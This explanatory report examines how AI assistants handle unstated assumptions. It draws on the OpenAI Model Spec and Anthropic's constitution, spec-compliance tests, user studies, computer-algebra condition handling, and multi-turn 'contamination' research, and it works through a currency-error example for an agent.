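The updated Spec's new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Context can reduce p a great deal. If a user has been discussing a six-year-old's fever, the assistant has little reason to assume an adult patient.

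But Mowshowitz reports that the model should use such information silently or naturally when possible, which is risky if the information is out of date. Suppose a parent mentioned a child's weight a year ago, and the assistant now uses it to work out a dose. The child has grown, but the dose looks normal and the parent doesn't know which weight it was based on. The Spec tells models not to overgeneralise from context or let it override details of the request, but neither warning clearly covers this case. Adding "for a child who weighs 14 kg" would let the parent spot the problem.

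OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also mention new guidance, introduced in August 2026, on requests with false or unsupported premises. The assistant can check a false premise because the user has stated it, but it has to think of an unstated condition itself.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more openly on judgment. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to "strict rules and decision procedures", and wants Claude to understand most situations well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written. An unofficial *Glossary* of the document explains "background desiderata" as implicit standards that a response should meet, even though the user might never mention them.

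Background desiderata, the unstated standards a response should meet, justify some silent assumptions. If someone asks for help with a paragraph of an English essay, they want the new version in English, and stating that assumption would only irritate them. Background desiderata are less helpful for conditions that vary between users, such as a patient's age, because no single assumption suits everyone.

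OpenAI and Anthropic seem fairly close on unstated conditions, although Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between them, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for preferring judgment to rules.

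An assistant that uses judgment can consider everything that Solve's rule leaves out, such as who is asking and how much harm a mistake would do. But users can't predict what it will decide, whereas they can look up Solve's rule in the documentation.

### Testing models against their own rules

A published rule describes how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

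Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, measured how well models followed such documents. They used GPT-4.1 to write test requests for each rule, collected answers from 16 models, and had language models judge whether each answer complied. The main scores come from answers that each company's own models gave, with the same model as the judge:

| Company | Rules tested | Average compliance |
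|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

These averages are weak evidence of how well models handle assumptions and clarifying questions, because a model could do well on most rules and badly on the rules that cover them. Scores for single rules would also be rough, since each rule had only 20 test requests. If a model complied with 15 of the 20, its true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the requests to produce a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often models comply in ordinary use.

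The results are also out of date. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rules came from the April 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the 2022 rules for Google's Sparrow. The test covered single replies, but the value of a clarifying question depends on what the assistant does after the user answers. Ahmed and colleagues suggest studying conversations with several turns in future work.

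Ahmed and colleagues also found a problem that would affect any similar test of flagged assumptions. One OpenAI rule requires models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to acknowledge their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. The judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The researchers blame the rule's narrow wording, which the judges followed too literally. A judge that applied "state assumptions" just as literally might rate the reply about paint that listed eight assumptions above the one that worked the important ones into the answer.

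## What happens to a condition after it is stated

A well-chosen condition has no effect if the reader skips it or the next step uses the result without it. The rule for deciding when to flag a condition assumed that 70% of the people who need a flag act on it, but that figure was invented, and experiments with real readers don't yet show the true share.

### Whether people act on stated assumptions

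The most detailed study, already two years old, is *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024). In its first part, the researchers watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption that ChatGPT had made. As the assumptions accumulated, people lost track of them and asked for an "undo button".

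The researchers then built two systems that listed the AI's assumptions and let users edit them before it wrote any code. A third system also listed assumptions, but it didn't let users edit them and ran its code immediately. Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each system. One task was to find the five best-rated Nivea products in a dataset that split the brand into several sub-brands. In trial runs, the AI had failed every task on every system, so the participants always had something to fix.

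In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained. This happened 13 times with the fixed list, and 10 and 8 times with the two editable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People felt more in control when they could edit the assumptions, but they weren't measurably better at catching mistakes. One participant said that with the fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

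These participants knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes, so ordinary users would probably miss more. But the 31 failures don't show how many people ignore a flag, because all three systems listed assumptions and the remaining errors weren't necessarily on the lists.

The study also found that some participants avoided changing early assumptions in the editable systems because doing so regenerated everything that followed and wiped out later edits. Someone might therefore read an assumption, disagree with it and still leave it alone.

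*MUSE* (2026) tested a tool that helps people supervise AI agents doing data science. Participants completed 90% of tasks in the two conditions that warned them about possible agent mistakes, compared with 50% in the one that didn't. This is encouraging, although the warnings may not have been the only difference between the conditions. The agents' most frequent mistake, at 56%, was an unverified assumption about the schema, meaning what the columns of a dataset contain. Yet participants responded to few warnings about how to interpret the schema or the subject matter, revising the work after two of them and asking about one. These warnings may be harder to act on because checking what a column means takes knowledge that isn't in the data.

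In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. Even if they check as often as they say, this is a poor way to catch a wrong assumption. If an assistant gives a parent the adult dose of paracetamol when the patient is a child, looking up the adult dose will confirm the figure without showing that it is wrong for the child.

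General warnings seem to change little. In an experiment from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. The disclaimer described AI tendencies such as making political opinions seem more extreme. The writers still endorsed the AI's text as reflecting their views. They may have thought the clearer writing was worth the possible distortion, and the disclaimer didn't identify what the AI had changed in their own paragraph.

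None of these studies gave people the same answer with and without a specific condition and counted how many acted on it. The evidence on readers is therefore limited, and the case for flagging conditions still rests mostly on common sense.

### Results that lose their conditions

Suppose someone works out the integral of x^n, notes that n can't be −1, and pastes only the formula into a report. Readers of the report see x^(n+1)/(n+1), which looks complete, so the assumption that was flagged in the original work is now silent. Stoutemyer's goal is to carry conditions into later results, which would prevent this within a single program but not when someone copies the formula by hand.

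Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem on a large scale in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*. The library is an online reference work from NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers translated its formulas into Maple and Mathematica and checked whether each system's results matched them. Each system first tried to simplify the difference between the two sides of a formula to zero. If that failed, it calculated both sides at a set of test values.

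Many of a formula's conditions are in an information box that a program can read. Others appear only in the surrounding text, or even in a title, where a reader can see them but the translation program couldn't use them. In Mathematica, 1,784 formulas failed the numerical test, mainly because of missing conditions and differences in which value to use for functions that have several, such as the complex logarithm. In many cases the library and Mathematica were both right, and the test had used values the formula wasn't meant to cover.

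Mathematica recovered some of the lost conditions itself. It confirmed 65 formulas only under a condition, and 15 of those conditions matched ones the library gave in the text but not in the box.

A program can also apply a condition where it isn't needed. The researchers' software copied conditions from a function's definition to the formulas that used the function. The library defines the gamma function, Γ(z), by an integral that requires the real part of z to be positive, but the function also has values elsewhere. The software applied this requirement to a formula for the size of Γ(iy), where y is real. The real part of iy is always zero, so the software excluded every test value and never tested the formula. Such cases were rare, and copying conditions helped overall.

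The most awkward results came from removing conditions on purpose. One formula in the library is

(1/π) ∫₀^π cos(z sin θ) dθ = J₀(z),

where J₀ is a Bessel function, a type of function common in physics. It holds for every complex number z. Mathematica instead returned J₀(|z|) with the condition that z is real. This is correct, because J₀ has the same value at x and −x. The researchers wanted an answer without a condition, so they applied a command called Normal. It removed the condition but left J₀(|z|) unchanged, when only J₀(z) is right without it. At z = i, the integral is about 1.27, but J₀(|i|) is about 0.77.

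Setting GenerateConditions to "None" made no difference, although it should have left the integral unevaluated. The researchers had to use "False", which fixed this integral but broke others. One of those was

∫_z^∞ (e^(−t)/t) dt.

By default, Mathematica gave the correct answer, Γ(0, z), for positive real z. With "False" it gave Γ(0, z) + ln z. A user who tested this at z = 1 would see nothing wrong, since ln 1 is zero. At z = 2 the integral is about 0.05, but the formula gives about 0.74. Wolfram confirmed some of the errors the researchers reported, and newer versions may have fixed them. Still, the example shows why it isn't safe to drop a condition and keep the formula, which may have taken its present form only because the condition was there.

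Watt (2009), in *On the Future of Computer Algebra Systems at the Threshold of 2010*, complained that the popular systems gave "essentially no assistance at case management". A notebook, the usual format for such work, records a single line of calculation, so a user following the case n = −1 alongside the general one has to remember which results belong to which case. Watt wanted users to be able to switch between contexts with different assumptions, as some earlier systems had allowed.

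He also said that a calculation should at least keep track of the conditions under which it is valid, such as which denominators must not be zero. His reason was partly legal. An engineer who signs off on a design has to record the justification for it, which may include a formula from a computer algebra system.

### Assumptions that survive a correction

An assistant reads its earlier replies in a conversation before writing the next one, so a guess in the first reply can influence the fifth, even if the user has corrected it in between.

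Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when a simulated user reveals a complete instruction one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours, having silently assumed that no snowballs melt.

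The study covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Models that received an instruction in pieces over several messages scored 39% lower on average than when they received it whole. Models that got all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording wasn't the main cause of the drop. Spreading the pieces over several messages made the models much less consistent. Their good runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

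Part of the explanation is that models answered too early and then relied on those answers. Longer replies also tended to contain more assumptions, which the researchers suggest models confused with the user's requirements. An assistant could therefore state an assumption openly in its second reply and treat it as a requirement by its sixth.

Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the facts arrived gradually and 76.6% when the user also restated them all at the end. It scored 90.9% when the same list came at the start of a new conversation. Since the final message contained the same facts, the remaining gap probably comes from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Someone whose chat has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with all the facts in the first message.

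All the models in that study are old, and the users were simulated. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It proposes a second model that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions before the assistant sees them. That might reduce wrong guesses, but the second model could also make silent assumptions.

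*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what remains of a wrong assumption after the user corrects it. In its example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo keeps a tone meant to impress a board.

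They call such leftovers contamination. In tests with two Gemini 2.5 models, contamination was about twice as high in code as in writing, probably because a program's whole structure can depend on an early guess. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. The Qwen model in Ambig-SWE had a similar problem when it searched for files the user had already named.

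A small experiment compared four ways of dealing with an unclear request:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then build the answer afresh | 0% | 0 |

Stating the assumptions reduced both problems by about a third. Asking worked better, but the old reading disappeared completely only when the model also started over instead of patching its earlier work. Lin and colleagues warn that this was a small test of prompts, judged by a Gemini model, and doesn't establish a general solution.

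More surprisingly, they found that 62.5% of the conversation summaries in one test turned an open question into a settled one. Many assistants write such summaries to save space in long conversations. Keeping an explicit ledger of the current state of the task made contamination worse, at 0.295 compared with 0.177 for the plain conversation, because the ledger could hold only one version of the task and a guess entered there looked like a fact.

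An assistant can lose track of a condition even when the user states it directly. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models follow a user's constraints over conversations of up to 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in the easier settings, and models had more trouble with constraints given one after another than with constraints given together. So an assistant that asks for a patient's age can still lose track of the answer later in the conversation.

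### A wrong currency, five steps later

An agent makes this harder to spot because it takes many steps before anyone looks at the result. Suppose a company in Germany asks an agent to pay for a new machine and keep the project within a budget of €15,000. The supplier's invoice is for "$14,000". The agent assumes US dollars, but the supplier is in Toronto and means Canadian dollars. At invented exchange rates of €0.90 and €0.64, the work goes like this:

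| Step | What the agent does | With the right currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 14,000 US dollars | 14,000 Canadian dollars |
| 2. Convert to euros | €12,600 | €8,960 |
| 3. Add €2,000 for installation and €3,000 for training | €17,600 | €13,960 |
| 4. Compare with the budget | €2,600 over | €1,040 under |
| 5. Adjust the plan | Cancel the training | Keep the training |
| 6. Prepare the payment | €12,600 | €8,960 |

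The mistake goes unnoticed until step 6, when the manager who approves the payment sees that it is too high. After step 2, every amount is in euros and correctly labelled, so the doubtful dollar sign no longer appears in the figures, just as an x that has been cancelled no longer appears in an algebraic answer.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents commit to assumptions early and then treat later results as confirmation. Here, the agent might see the budget overrun at step 4 as an ordinary problem to solve rather than a possible reason to recheck the invoice.

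If the manager now writes "that invoice is in Canadian dollars", the agent will probably correct the payment to €8,960. But it may not reinstate the training, which was cancelled only because of the wrong exchange rate. The project is comfortably within budget without the training, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

Current models aren't very good at going through another agent's work afterwards to find such decisions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, removed key conditions from documents describing software projects. They then asked eight models which important behaviours in the finished code the documents no longer specified. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 0.49 out of 1 unaided and 0.56 with a tool that organises the evidence. The study also used 100 real coding sessions, many of which contained a decision the user later objected to. No model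 scored above 0.52 at identifying what the user should have checked.

### Keeping the assumption with the result

It would be easier if the agent wrote the assumption down when it made it. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, designed a record of this kind for computer code. Each entry describes an assumption, why the model made it, what the alternatives were, how serious a mistake would be, and which lines of code depend on it. If a developer changes an entry, the system rewrites only those lines. For the invoice, a record could look like this:

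| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The invoice is in US dollars |
| Basis | Step 1; the invoice shows only "$" |
| Alternatives | Canadian or Australian dollars |
| Status | Not confirmed |
| Used in | Euro price, total, budget check, cancelled training, payment |

The last row would help most after the manager's correction. The agent could redo everything on the list, including the decision about the training, and leave the installation cost unchanged. A spreadsheet already does part of this by updating every total that depends on the exchange rate when that cell changes, but it can't undo an email that cancelled a course.

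The status row could prevent that email. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a ledger for personal assistants in which every entry is confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them. Before any action with side effects, the assistant looks for a relevant entry, and if that entry is still pending it has to ask. Under this rule, the agent would stop at step 5 and ask the manager about the currency before cancelling anything. (This particular ledger is updated only after a session ends, so the invoice agent would have to write its entries sooner.)

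However, the labels have to be right. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) presents a web agent that keeps only its last three steps in view but stores important facts separately, each with a category, a level of confidence and the step it came from. At step 6, such an agent would no longer see step 1 but could still see that the currency came from that step. Its categories include "observation", "constraint" and "derived", but not "assumption". If the agent filed "US dollars" as an observation, the currency would appear to have been printed on the invoice. The same fault made the single-version ledger worse than no ledger.

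A record also leaves out any assumption the model doesn't recognise as one. In tests on 180 short programs, Wu's best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for finding the right kinds of assumption, but only 0.66 when it had to identify the actual decision. Another language model had written most of the reference answers, so these scores are uncertain. Finding the lines that depend on an assumption was no easier, with at most 64% correct on the examples that people had checked. An agent that relied on an incomplete "used in" list might fix the payment but overlook the training.

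The programs in that test averaged 11 lines and contained nearly four assumptions each. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would have about 350, far too many for anyone to review. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which treats unrecorded assumptions as a security risk, therefore aims to make the critical ones visible rather than capture every background belief. It also recommends attaching each assumption to the claims it supports, so that a change in one prompts a review of the other.

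The agent can keep a long list of assumptions and show the manager only the doubtful one. A payment request for "€12,600, assuming the invoice is in US dollars" lets the manager check the currency before the money leaves the account.
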